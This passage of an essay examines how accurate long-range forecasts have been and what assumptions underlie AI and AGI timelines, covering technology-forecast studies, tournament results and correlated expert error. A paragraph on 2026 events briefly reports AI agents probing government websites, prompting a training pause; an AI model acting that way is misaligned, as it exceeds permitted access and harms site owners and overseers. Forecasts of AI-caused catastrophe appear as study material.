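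These projections deserve little weight. The curves are based on forecasts at three horizons, the longest being 25 years. The formula also climbs towards 1, the score of a person who is always certain and always wrong, so whatever the data, every curve eventually passes 0.25, the score for answering 50% to everything. Answering 50% is also a poor way to forecast rare events, so beating that score at year 100 is a modest achievement.

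The 1997 participants did forecast a full century ahead on one question. They estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years.

| Average forecast in 1997 of nuclear use | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Other participants | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon between the forecasts and 2022, so the specialists have the better scores so far. Their record doesn't help in choosing between the two groups' 50- and 100-year forecasts, which are almost the same. It also depends heavily on how one period of history went. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have averaged 0.85 and the others 0.73, where lower is better.

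The hundred-year forecasts can't be scored until 2097 unless someone uses a nuclear weapon first. Tetlock and colleagues say the evidence for long-range skill in geopolitics was all anecdotal before their study, which scores probabilities only as far as year 25. Anyone who claims that experts are well calibrated over a century therefore goes at least 75 years beyond the best data.

### Forecasts of technology

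Studies of technology forecasts cover slightly longer periods, but nearly all of them grade predictions made without probabilities. The most famous set comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely before the century ended. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experienced technologists rated how each prediction had turned out, on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". Kahn and Wiener were right that businesses would widely adopt computers and that satellites would broadcast to homes, but wrong that people would hibernate for months and that mining companies would dig with nuclear explosives.

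About 45 of the 100 forecasts earned a rating good enough to count as accurate. Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016) compares this with how confident the two men had been. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. They also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, on which they would have accepted odds of up to five to one. Five to one corresponds to a probability of 83%, so Muehlhauser infers that they must have put each of the first hundred higher than that. If we take 90% for each, their Brier score works out at

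(0.45 × 0.01) + (0.55 × 0.81) = 0.45,

which is much worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by answering 50% throughout. A kinder reading is possible, since they may have meant only that most of the hundred had a good chance. Muehlhauser thinks they would still come out as overconfident.

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory reported a much better result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 predictions about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as available if anyone in any advanced country had a fully tested system, offered it for sale, or used it even experimentally. The average grade was 0.76.

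Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to judge, which probably made the forecasters' record look better. But they also turned "it is possible, if research succeeds" into "this will be available", which was harsh on cautious forecasters because it made them look bolder than they were. The results also depend on the measure used. By the same grades, 81% of the predictions were at least half right and 73% were more than half right. Kott and Perconti also report that 89% pointed to a promising direction of research, but a prediction can pass that test even if the technology still doesn't exist.

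Their more serious worry is that they graded only technologies that at least one of the five sources had predicted, which left out important ones that none of them mentioned. A forecaster who made ten safe predictions but missed an invention that changed warfare would get full marks. For someone planning around AI, an unforeseen breakthrough in 2035 would matter at least as much as a predicted one that fails to arrive.

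### Why one study finds 14% and another 76%

The 14% success rate for technology forecasts beyond ten years comes from *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). Kott and Perconti found a rate of 76%, but they defined success differently. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. Suppose a 1995 forecast said that a certain weapon would exist in 2020, and engineers finished it in 2005. The horizon is 25 years, so Fye and colleagues would accept any date from mid-2012 to mid-2027 and would count this forecast as a failure. Kott and Perconti would count it as a success because they ask only whether the weapon exists by 2020.

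| Study | What it graded | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 forecasts from 1967 for 2000 | average rating of "Okay" or better | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | dated technology forecasts, 11 or more years ahead | event within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts from the 1990s for 2020 | available anywhere by 2020, with part marks | 76% |

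These rates mean little unless we know how hard the predictions were, which is one reason Muehlhauser gives for learning so little from his 2019 review of long-range forecasting. To judge difficulty, we would want to know what a simple rule or a poll of educated people would have predicted at the time, and hardly anyone collected such answers. One old study allows a crude comparison with chance. In 1981, its forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right, a result that coin tossing would match or beat about one time in twenty.

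Muehlhauser found that many old forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and he asks whether a machine that could pass an IQ test and do nothing else would qualify. Other forecasts are clear but hard to check. Whether 400 cities had more than a million people in 2000, as one forecast predicted, depends on how one draws city boundaries and which statistics one uses. Most forecasters gave no probabilities, so readers cannot tell how confident they were in the predictions that turned out wrong. As far as Muehlhauser could find, the people who ran the best-known forecasting exercises never checked the results, so forecasters had little reason to be careful. Studies that found one forecasting method more accurate than another were seldom designed to show why.

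Some of these problems remain even when the researchers work carefully. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), commissioned by Muehlhauser's employer, Open Philanthropy, graded forecasts of ten years or more about the economy, population, energy and other subjects. Mullins's team drew 769 forecasts from 16 documents but could establish the outcomes of only 435. The rest may have been easier or harder than the ones the team could check. Mullins concludes that forecasts at every horizon beat uninformed guessing, but Muehlhauser is not convinced by her model of an uninformed guess.

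Mullins also found no difference in accuracy between forecasts of 10 years, 11–20 years and more than 20 years, whereas Fye and colleagues found that accuracy drops as the horizon grows. Both could be right if accuracy falls during the first decade and then levels off, because Fye and colleagues included forecasts of only a few years. But I would not draw conclusions from the comparison, because their forecasts were all about technology and most of hers may not have been.

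Experts seem to be worse at predicting when something will happen than whether it will happen at all. In the data from Fye and colleagues, forecasts made by consulting experts had the highest share of events that eventually occurred, but quantitative methods came closer on timing. Mullins likewise found that trend analysis was more accurate than expert opinion. This is a problem for AI timelines based on surveys of researchers, because those surveys ask experts for dates.

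Forecasts about information technology have also done better than forecasts about other technologies. Albright's judges found about 80% of the 1967 forecasts on computers and communication correct, and no more than half in any other field. Kott and Perconti's average score was 0.87 for sensing, computing and communication and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Albright suggests that the steady fall in the cost of computing was already visible in 1967 and made long forecasts possible. AI has benefited from the same trend, which is some reason to think it can be forecast too. But a forecaster in 1967 could predict widespread office computers by assuming that machines like the existing ones would get cheaper. Predicting when AGI will arrive also requires knowing how much computing it needs and whether anything besides computing is still missing.

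### How well people have forecast AI

The best direct evidence on AI comes from the resolved questions of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 89 specialists and 80 superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Three of the four AI questions concerned benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. The fourth concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

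| Probability given in 2022 to what happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Each group's errors are better counted as one large mistake about the pace of AI between 2022 and 2025 than as four separate ones, and the superforecasters' mistake was larger. The same advances in language models raised all four scores, so a forecaster who underestimated those advances would get every question wrong. Multiplying the probabilities as if the results were independent exaggerates how badly both groups did, giving all four results a combined probability of about 0.2% for the specialists and about 0.003% for the superforecasters.

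The specialists' smaller error might reflect knowledge of AI or just a greater faith in technology. In the same tournament, forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, and the specialists were again the more optimistic group. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the true figure was $7.50. Specialists expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. A general tendency to expect fast progress would explain both the specialists' smaller error on AI and their larger error on climate technology, and four AI questions are too few to rule this out.

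Combining the forecasts helped here too. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but it did not beat a simple extension of current trends. This gives some reason to doubt that a survey of experts contains information about 2080 that a trend line lacks.

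The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers are consistent with the tournament results, since the forecast date for HLMI has moved earlier from round to round. A well-calibrated forecaster should revise her forecasts when news arrives, but she shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the revision. If she expects to bring her date forward next year, she has reason to bring it forward now. A long run of revisions in one direction would therefore suggest that she updates too slowly. The HLMI revisions don't amount to such a run, because nearly all of the change came after 2022 and different people answered each time. The FAOL date has moved in both directions. The HLMI revisions are still consistent with researchers having been surprised by the speed of recent progress.

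There is therefore very little evidence that AI experts can forecast AI accurately over decades. The first AI Impacts round is only ten years old, and the tournament's results cover about three years, during which AI progressed faster than the specialists predicted. That error doesn't imply that AGI will come sooner than they say. Systems can improve at exams and competition mathematics much faster than they learn to do whole jobs, so a forecaster who was wrong about test results could still be right about when AI will be able to do those jobs.

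The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligent machines, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has, that outcome will have been nine times as likely under the specialists' forecast as under the superforecasters'. If he hasn't, the outcome will have been only about 1.1 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast (99% against 91%), so it would do little to show which group forecast better.

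## The assumptions behind a long-range AI forecast

The specialists in the 2022 tournament underestimated how fast AI would improve. A forecast for 2080 or 2300 can also fail because of something the forecaster never thought to estimate, such as whether anyone will still be doing AI research by then. Forecasts depend on worldview assumptions, which are background beliefs about minds, society or progress that forecasters seldom state or test.

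An ordinary parameter is a quantity that the forecaster knows she has to estimate, such as how quickly computing gets cheaper. If she is unsure of it, she can use a range of values, and her forecast will then cover a wider range of dates. But a wider range doesn't protect her against a false worldview assumption. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives an example from geology. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the way it conducts heat to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His range didn't account for radioactive decay, which heats the Earth from inside and which nobody had yet discovered. The Earth is actually about 4.5 billion years old, more than a hundred times his upper figure.

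An assumption can become a parameter. For example, a forecaster might assume that AI research won't be banned, but if she estimates the probability of a ban and includes it in her model, that probability is now a parameter.

### Correcting a forecast for a doubtful assumption

Ord and colleagues were writing about disasters that scientists consider very unlikely. When a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, they point out, that is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. The same reasoning works for a worldview assumption W and an event X:

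P(X) = P(X | W) P(W) + P(X | not W) P(not W).

Suppose an expert who takes W for granted gives AGI a 90% chance by 2100. Suppose also that W has an 85% chance of being true, and that AGI would have only a 20% chance by 2100 if W were false. Then

P(AGI by 2100) = (0.9 × 0.85) + (0.2 × 0.15) = 0.765 + 0.03 = 79.5%.

These inputs are invented. The 20% is the hardest to estimate, because it describes a world that the expert's model leaves out, but it has little effect on the answer here. The answer would be 76.5% if it were 0%, and 84% if it were 50%. P(W) matters more. If it were 70% instead of 85%, the answer would fall to 69%.

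The correction is right only if the expert assumed W when she gave her 90%. If she had already lowered her forecast because she doubted W, the formula would count the same doubt twice. We can seldom tell from survey answers which she did. The AI Impacts question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a partial exception, since respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption.

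In Ord and colleagues' example, the report's estimate of the risk of disaster is one in a billion. Its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a more extreme case, in which a physicist put the chance that the Large Hadron Collider would produce a disastrous black hole below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that physicists have made some mistake is far greater than that.

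Forecasts close to 100% are just as fragile as forecasts close to zero. Suppose the expert gives AGI a 99% chance by 2300 if W is true, and we give it a 30% chance if W is false. The formula gives about 89%, so the chance of no AGI by 2300 rises from 1% to 11%. More than nine-tenths of that 11% comes from worlds in which W is false, so a better estimate of chip prices would hardly change the total.

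Choosing a value for P(W) is a matter of judgement, because nobody has counted how often worldview assumptions turn out to be wrong. For scientific papers, Ord and colleagues use retraction rates to estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred contain serious errors. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses the risks of AI, argues that planners have to use rough, disputed probabilities when doing nothing is itself a choice. Leaving P(W) out of the calculation amounts to setting it at 100%, which is usually a worse judgement than a rough estimate.

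### Four assumptions and two dates

Most AI timelines rely on four beliefs of this kind:

1. Machines can do whatever brains do.
2. Research effort continues.
3. Societies permit the work.
4. More of the present inputs, mainly computing power and data, will be enough.

If each belief had a 96% chance of being true and they were independent, all four would hold with probability 0.96⁴ = 85%.

The table uses only invented figures to show how much each belief matters to forecasts for two dates. The last two columns show how many percentage points a forecast falls if the belief has a 10% chance of being false.

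| What happens | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2300 | Loss for 2050 | Loss for 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four beliefs are true | 50% | 98% | – | – |
| Machines cannot match brains | 0% | 0% | 5.0 | 9.8 |
| Research effort fades | 45% | 70% | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Governments ban the work | 15% | 90% | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| AGI needs new ideas | 20% | 90% | 3.0 | 0.8 |

Bans and missing ideas mainly weaken the forecast for 2050, because both obstacles tend to disappear with time. A slow decline in research would mostly weaken the forecast for 2300. If machines cannot match brains at all, choosing a later date doesn't make the forecast more likely to come true.

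### Machines can do whatever brains do

On the computational view, thinking is a kind of information processing. A brain is a physical organ whose cells follow physical laws, and a computer can in principle imitate any process that follows definite rules. Evolution produced human intelligence without a designer, so some arrangement of matter can be intelligent.

Forecasters on both sides of the AI risk debate seem to accept that powerful AI is possible. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that both the worried and the sceptical participants in a 2023 collaboration gave powerful AI roughly a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. The remaining 10% or so covers every reason it might not arrive by then, so the typical participant must have thought it even less likely that powerful AI is impossible.

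The assumption is about ability, not consciousness. The definitions of AGI and HLMI describe what a machine can do, so a machine that did every job with no inner experience would satisfy them. Even if a computer could never be conscious, as some philosophers think, the forecasts need not change. Some people confuse the two. One sceptic in the collaboration doubted that larger versions of existing models would become sentient, and concluded that AI far beyond human ability was not inevitable by 2100. But the sceptic also gave "independent agency" as another name for sentience, and so may have meant something closer to ability.

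The physicist Roger Penrose denies that computation can account for human ability. His argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Gödel showed how to write, for any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic, a statement G that means, in effect, "the system cannot prove G". G is true, but the system cannot prove it. Penrose argues that human mathematicians can still see that G is true. He concludes that no system of rules captures their understanding, and that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can reproduce.

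The usual reply is that mathematicians can see only that G is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that too. To go further, a mathematician would have to know that the rules describing her own reasoning never lead to a contradiction, but real mathematicians make mistakes. Gödel's theorem therefore doesn't distinguish people from machines unless people are infallible. According to *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019), specialists including Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman worried that claims of this kind treat human thinkers as infallible. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies incompleteness to language models and accepts that human reasoning has the same limit if we model it as a finite system of rules.

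Even if Penrose were right, a machine that couldn't recognize some truths about arithmetic might still do nearly every job. His argument matters more for the HLMI definition than for most others, because HLMI requires machines to do every task better than people. If brains did exploit some unknown physical process, engineers might eventually build machines that used it too.

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith conclude that engineers cannot build AGI. They argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system of brain, body and surroundings, that nobody can write mathematical models that predict such systems well enough, and that computers can only run mathematical models.

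However, a machine can match what a system achieves without predicting how that system behaves. Chess programs beat grandmasters, although nobody can model a grandmaster's brain. Landgrebe and Smith also argued that machines would not master human language. That claim is harder to defend than it was in 2022, because language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, though they could reply that speaking fluently is not the same as mastering a language.

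A more technical objection comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept the idea of cognition as computation, but argue that nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by training a machine on examples of human behaviour. In their theorem, a learner receives pairs consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. It has to find a program, no longer than some limit, that satisfies

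Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n).

Here A(s) is the program's behaviour in situation s, Bₛ is the set of acceptable behaviours in that situation, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction is the success rate of choosing at random. The learner only has to beat that rate by a small margin, ε(n), which may shrink as situations become more complex, but not too quickly.

The proof works by contradiction. It assumes that an efficient learner of this kind exists and is given data from a source where either some short program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The learner would beat chance in the first case and fail in the second, so its performance would reveal which kind of source it had. But computer scientists already regard telling these cases apart as intractable, meaning that the time required becomes impractical as problems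 get larger, so no such learner exists. According to a conference report by Neerlandistiek (2024), the result holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". In a talk abstract for MathPsych, van Rooij concludes that AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a gap in this proof. The learner in the proof must handle data from almost any source, but a builder of AGI needs it to handle only human behaviour, which is highly structured. A chess player's moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would show that machines cannot learn to recognise the pictures in ImageNet, an image collection, though they already do. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. The theorem establishes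 only that no efficient method learns everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

A defender of the proof could reply that people sometimes carry out procedures whose results nobody can learn to predict, such as encrypting a message with a secret random key. Guerzhoy answers that failing to predict those results isn't an important obstacle, and that the defender would have to find unlearnable behaviour that matters. Repairing the proof would require a precise mathematical description of human behaviour and an allowance for a learning program's built-in biases, which make some patterns easier for it to find. Guerzhoy argues that nobody has shown that learning human behaviour is infeasible, but he doesn't claim to have shown that it is feasible.

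None of these arguments gives much reason to think machines face an absolute barrier, so the table's 10% is probably too high. A 2% chance of such a barrier would take one percentage point off the forecast for 2050 and two off the forecast for 2300. It would also cap the forecast for any date at 98%. A repaired version of the van Rooij theorem would lower the forecasts less, because it would rule out only learning from human behaviour and leave open other ways of building AGI.

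### Research effort continues

*The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, shows how a falling population could halt progress. In its models of economic growth, new ideas come from people, so fewer people produce fewer ideas. If birth rates stay too low to replace each generation, the population shrinks towards zero and knowledge levels off.

A simplified calculation shows what this could mean for AI. Let research effort shrink by a fraction η each year, and measure it in years of work at the 2026 level. The total amount of research done after t years is

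(1 − e^(−ηt)) / η,

which never exceeds 1/η. If effort shrinks by 1% a year, all future research together adds up to 100 years of work at today's rate.

| Research done after 2026, in years of present effort | Constant effort | Effort shrinking 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| by 2050 | 24 | 21 |
| by 2100 | 74 | 52 |
| by 2300 | 274 | 94 |
| ever | no limit | 100 |

The constant-effort and shrinking-effort cases differ little by 2050. If AGI needs another 80 years of work at the present level of effort, it arrives in 2106 with constant effort and around 2187 with shrinking effort. If it needs 120 years, it never arrives in the shrinking-effort case.

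The United Nations expects the world's population to keep growing until about the 2080s, and even a shrinking population can put a larger share of its people into research. Birth rates could also recover, or AI systems could take over most of the research.

The economist Robin Hanson expects the fall in population to nearly stop innovation, possibly for centuries, until groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish, have grown enough to reverse the decline. If he is right, AGI will come either before the pause or long afterwards, so a sensible forecast would have two peaks in probability with a long gap between them. The gamma curves that AI Impacts fits to survey answers have at most one peak, so they cannot represent this view even if a respondent holds it.

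War, disease or some other disaster could also interrupt research by destroying the institutions that support it. If civilisation had a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year, the chance of at least one collapse would be about 2% by 2050 and 24% by 2300. Survivors might rebuild and resume the work, so a collapse would not necessarily rule out AGI by 2300. Some sceptics in the 2023 collaboration considered a scenario in which AI causes the collapse, people recover, and they then either control AI or choose not to build it again.

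Smaller shocks might not slow AI at all. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the median worried participant gave an 11.5% chance that two major powers would declare war by 2030 and remain at war for at least a year. If this happened, the participant's estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would rise from 25% to 40%, so the typical worried forecaster evidently didn't expect such a war to make the century safer by delaying AI. A sharp fall in investment would matter more to the sceptics. The median sceptic gave a 5% chance that annual corporate investment in AI would fall by 2030 to a quarter of its 2021 level or less. If it did, the sceptic's already tiny estimate of catastrophe would halve.

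### Societies permit it

A technology can be possible and affordable but still absent because governments forbid it. Many countries have banned reproductive cloning for more than twenty years, and nobody is known to have cloned a human being. AI is worth far more money than cloning, so a ban on it would be harder to keep, but the most advanced systems need large data centres, which are hard to hide.

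In 2023 the sceptics gave a median 3% chance of an international agreement by 2030 that stopped AI research and development for at least six months. But they took restraint in the longer run seriously, giving a median 20.4% chance that by 2100 someone would have developed powerful AI without its coming into wide use, whether because of high costs, a collective decision or some other reason. The worried group's median for this was 4%.

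Whether this kind of restraint would count as a delay depends on the definition. The HLMI question is about what is feasible, so a working system that never left the laboratory would count. Under the definition used by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), AGI must be commercially available, so a lasting ban on sales could prevent it from ever arriving. A ban on research would delay both HLMI and AGI.

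Events in 2026 suggest that permission can change quickly. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks that summer. In September, the Associated Press reported that the company had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. The same month, Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the industry to coordinate the speed of progress. But Donald Trump said that the United States would not slow down.

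A company's pause of a few weeks has almost no effect on a forecast for 2050, and none of these pauses was the enforced international halt that the sceptics considered. But they show that companies will sometimes stop profitable work because of safety concerns, and a forecaster who ignores this leaves out a real possibility. Some participants in the 2023 collaboration changed their forecasts for similar reasons. Six of the eleven worried participants lowered their estimates of the probability of catastrophe, and three of them cited the response of policymakers and the public. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown or halt in research had come to seem more likely.

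The effect of a ban on AGI research on a long-range forecast depends mainly on how long the ban lasts. If governments banned AGI research today and the ban had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 62% chance of surviving until 2050 but only a 0.4% chance of surviving until 2300. It could last longer if each generation grew more used to it or if a world government enforced it, but it could end sooner if one country broke it. Even if a long ban ended before 2300, it could push AI research into a period when the population is falling, so the chance that a ban delays AGI past 2300 is higher than 0.4%.

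### More of the present inputs suffice

Many forecasts that put AGI in the 2030s extrapolate from computing power. No one knows how much computing power AGI requires, but developers are increasing the amount they use so quickly that they may soon reach it. Suppose the requirement is equally likely to fall within any of the next ten tenfold increases. If developers complete one increase every two years, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years. If growth then slows to one increase every decade, the remaining 50% is spread over the following fifty years. The same reasoning produces both a high chance of AGI soon and a substantial chance that it takes decades longer.

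Most of the worried group expected existing methods, or modest extensions of them, to be enough for AGI. One estimated that AI was becoming ten times more efficient every two years and that higher spending was adding another factor of ten. Another thought that more computing power would not be enough on its own, but that developers could reach AGI by cleverly combining ideas they already had. Several sceptics thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. Two said that models would gain only a limited amount from reading text. Both said they would change their minds if AI could learn from sensory data as people do.

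Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who studies how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, gave a detailed version of the sceptical view in 2023. He thinks the first AGI will probably need several important new ideas about intelligence, comparable to probability theory or gradient descent, the method by which neural networks learn from their errors. He argues that rapid growth in computing makes AGI likely soon only if every other necessary input is growing too, and the supply of people with deep new ideas isn't growing nearly as fast. Many of the new researchers work on similar things, and one discovery often has to wait for another. He also rejects the argument that AGI must be close because nobody can name a remaining obstacle. He compares this to expecting a bridge to stand because nobody sees a reason for it to fall, when engineers have to make it stand.

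His own rough median was about 2075, with a long tail, and he held it without great confidence. AI has since improved a great deal, including at competition mathematics, which counts somewhat against his view. But he had argued that models do best on tasks that are short, easy to score and well covered by their training data, and competition problems fit that description fairly well. Stronger evidence against him would be a system that formed useful new concepts in a field where it had few examples to learn from.

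The number of missing ideas makes a large difference to a forecast for 2050. Suppose researchers must find k ideas one after another and each takes τ years on average, with the same chance of success in every year. The chance that they have found all of them within t years is

1 − e^(−t/τ) Σ (t/τ)ʲ / j!,

where the sum runs from j = 0 to j = k − 1. With an invented average of 15 years per idea, starting in 2026, this gives:

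| Missing ideas | All found by 2050 | All found by 2300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | over 99% |
| 3 | 22% | over 99% |
| 5 | 2% | over 99% |

People who disagree about the number of missing ideas can therefore disagree completely about 2050 and still agree about 2300. The 90% in the earlier table is lower because one idea might be far harder than the rest. All these figures also depend on research continuing. If effort shrinks as in the Jones example, what looks like a delay of a few decades can become permanent.

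A mistaken assumption can also make a forecast too late. A forecaster who is sure that AGI needs new ideas may put it in the 2070s, and if she is wrong, it could arrive decades earlier. Doubting a worldview assumption moves a forecast towards what would happen if the assumption were false, which may be earlier or later.

### Two groups with different assumptions

The 2023 collaboration is the most thorough attempt so far to find out how much disagreement about AI comes from such background beliefs. One group put the probability of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%. If the groups had disagreed mainly about what AI would do in the next few years, their forecasts should have differed sharply on some question about 2030.

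Yet even answering the question about dangerous abilities such as self-copying would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair. Rosenberg and colleagues show why with two participants they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at about 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If the answer is yes, Yael's estimate rises to 30.5% and Blake's barely changes, which widens the gap. If it is no, Yael's estimate falls to 19.4% and the gap narrows by a few points. A no is more likely, so on average the two estimates move slightly closer.

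The answers to fewer than half of the study's questions would bring a typical pair closer together. Learning whether AI could solve new mathematical problems would push them slightly further apart, as would learning whether the world economy had grown by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of such growth was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower chance than anyone in the worried group. But participants split almost evenly over whether growth that fast would make a catastrophe more or less likely.

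Forecasters with different background beliefs can draw different conclusions from the same event. Both groups gave a 5% chance that by 2030 experts chosen by the worried group would agree on a theoretical solution to the problem of aligning AI. If that happened, the median worried participant would lower their forecast from 25% to 2%, while the sceptics wouldn't change theirs. The groups differed because the worried one put far more trust in theoretical arguments.

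The groups also started from different views of history. Sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, and that a catastrophe would need many separate things to go wrong. Worried participants recalled that the arrival of humans had driven many large mammals to extinction, and thought that survival would need many things to go right. This difference can greatly change a forecast. Given four independent events that each have a 50% chance, the probability of catastrophe is about 6% if catastrophe requires all four, and about 94% if survival does.

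Discussion did little to reduce the gap, although each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Karger and colleagues also found that four months of discussion moved neither side much in the larger 2022 tournament. Scholars who study a question jointly with their opponents report more movement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said that they had not, and 41% said that it was complicated. But those scholars could usually run an experiment together, which forecasters who disagree about the year 2100 cannot do.

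The two groups' forecasts were closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and about a wider set of bad outcomes. Besides extinction, these included the loss of half the human population and a severe fall in human wellbeing.

| Median chance that AI causes one of these outcomes | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
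| not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100% because each is the median of separate answers. Taken at face value, the last row shows that the worried group put the chance of at least one of these outcomes at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. The Forecasting Research Institute treats this as substantial evidence that the disagreement shrinks over longer periods. But part of the agreement comes from the wider definition, since counting the milder outcomes raises the sceptics' figure from 0.12% to 7.6% even for the period before 2100.

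The rest of the agreement comes from the sceptics' belief that dangerous AI will take centuries. They thought that even after powerful AI arrived, some important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and society might choose not to use what it had built. For these reasons, they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future about four centuries later than the worried group did. Three of the eleven sceptics said this would never happen.

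These long-range answers may not be stable. Rosenberg and colleagues twice asked whether AI would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When worried participants spent about ten minutes on the question, they treated such events as a strong reason to raise their estimates of catastrophe. When they spent about an hour, such events would have led the median participant to lower the estimate from 28.4% to 17%, perhaps because early disasters might provoke a response. Many participants described their forecasts as extremely speculative, and the researchers say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods.

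## How thousands of experts can share one error

A survey of thousands of AI researchers should be more accurate than asking one of them, because individual mistakes partly cancel out. *Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) recounts the classic example, from a livestock show in Plymouth where people guessed the weight of an ox. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton found that their combined guess was less than 1% too high. But if the ox had just drunk 50 litres of water and nobody knew, nearly every guess would have been about 50 kilograms too low, and collecting more guesses would not have helped.

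Correlated error is error that many forecasters share, so averaging their answers does not remove it. A mistaken assumption about the world would produce it if most forecasters held that assumption. For example, if most AI researchers assume that research will continue, and it doesn't, their forecasts for 2150 will be wrong for the same reason.

### What averaging removes

Expert i's forecast can be written as

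truth + b + eᵢ,

where b is an error that everyone makes and eᵢ is that expert's own. The average of n forecasts misses the truth by b plus the average of the individual errors. If those are independent and have a standard deviation of s, their average typically has a size of about s/√n, which shrinks as n grows. The shared error b stays the same.

Suppose s is 30 years and b is 15 years. With 2,778 experts, the individual errors add about 0.6 years to the error of the average, while the shared error adds 15. Doubling the number of experts would reduce the 0.6 to 0.4 but leave the 15 unchanged. We can estimate s from how much the survey answers differ, but the answers contain no information about b. The narrow band around the AI Impacts curve therefore leaves out any error the respondents share.

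Averaging is still worthwhile. For any set of forecasts,

(error of the average)² = (average squared error) − (variance of the forecasts).

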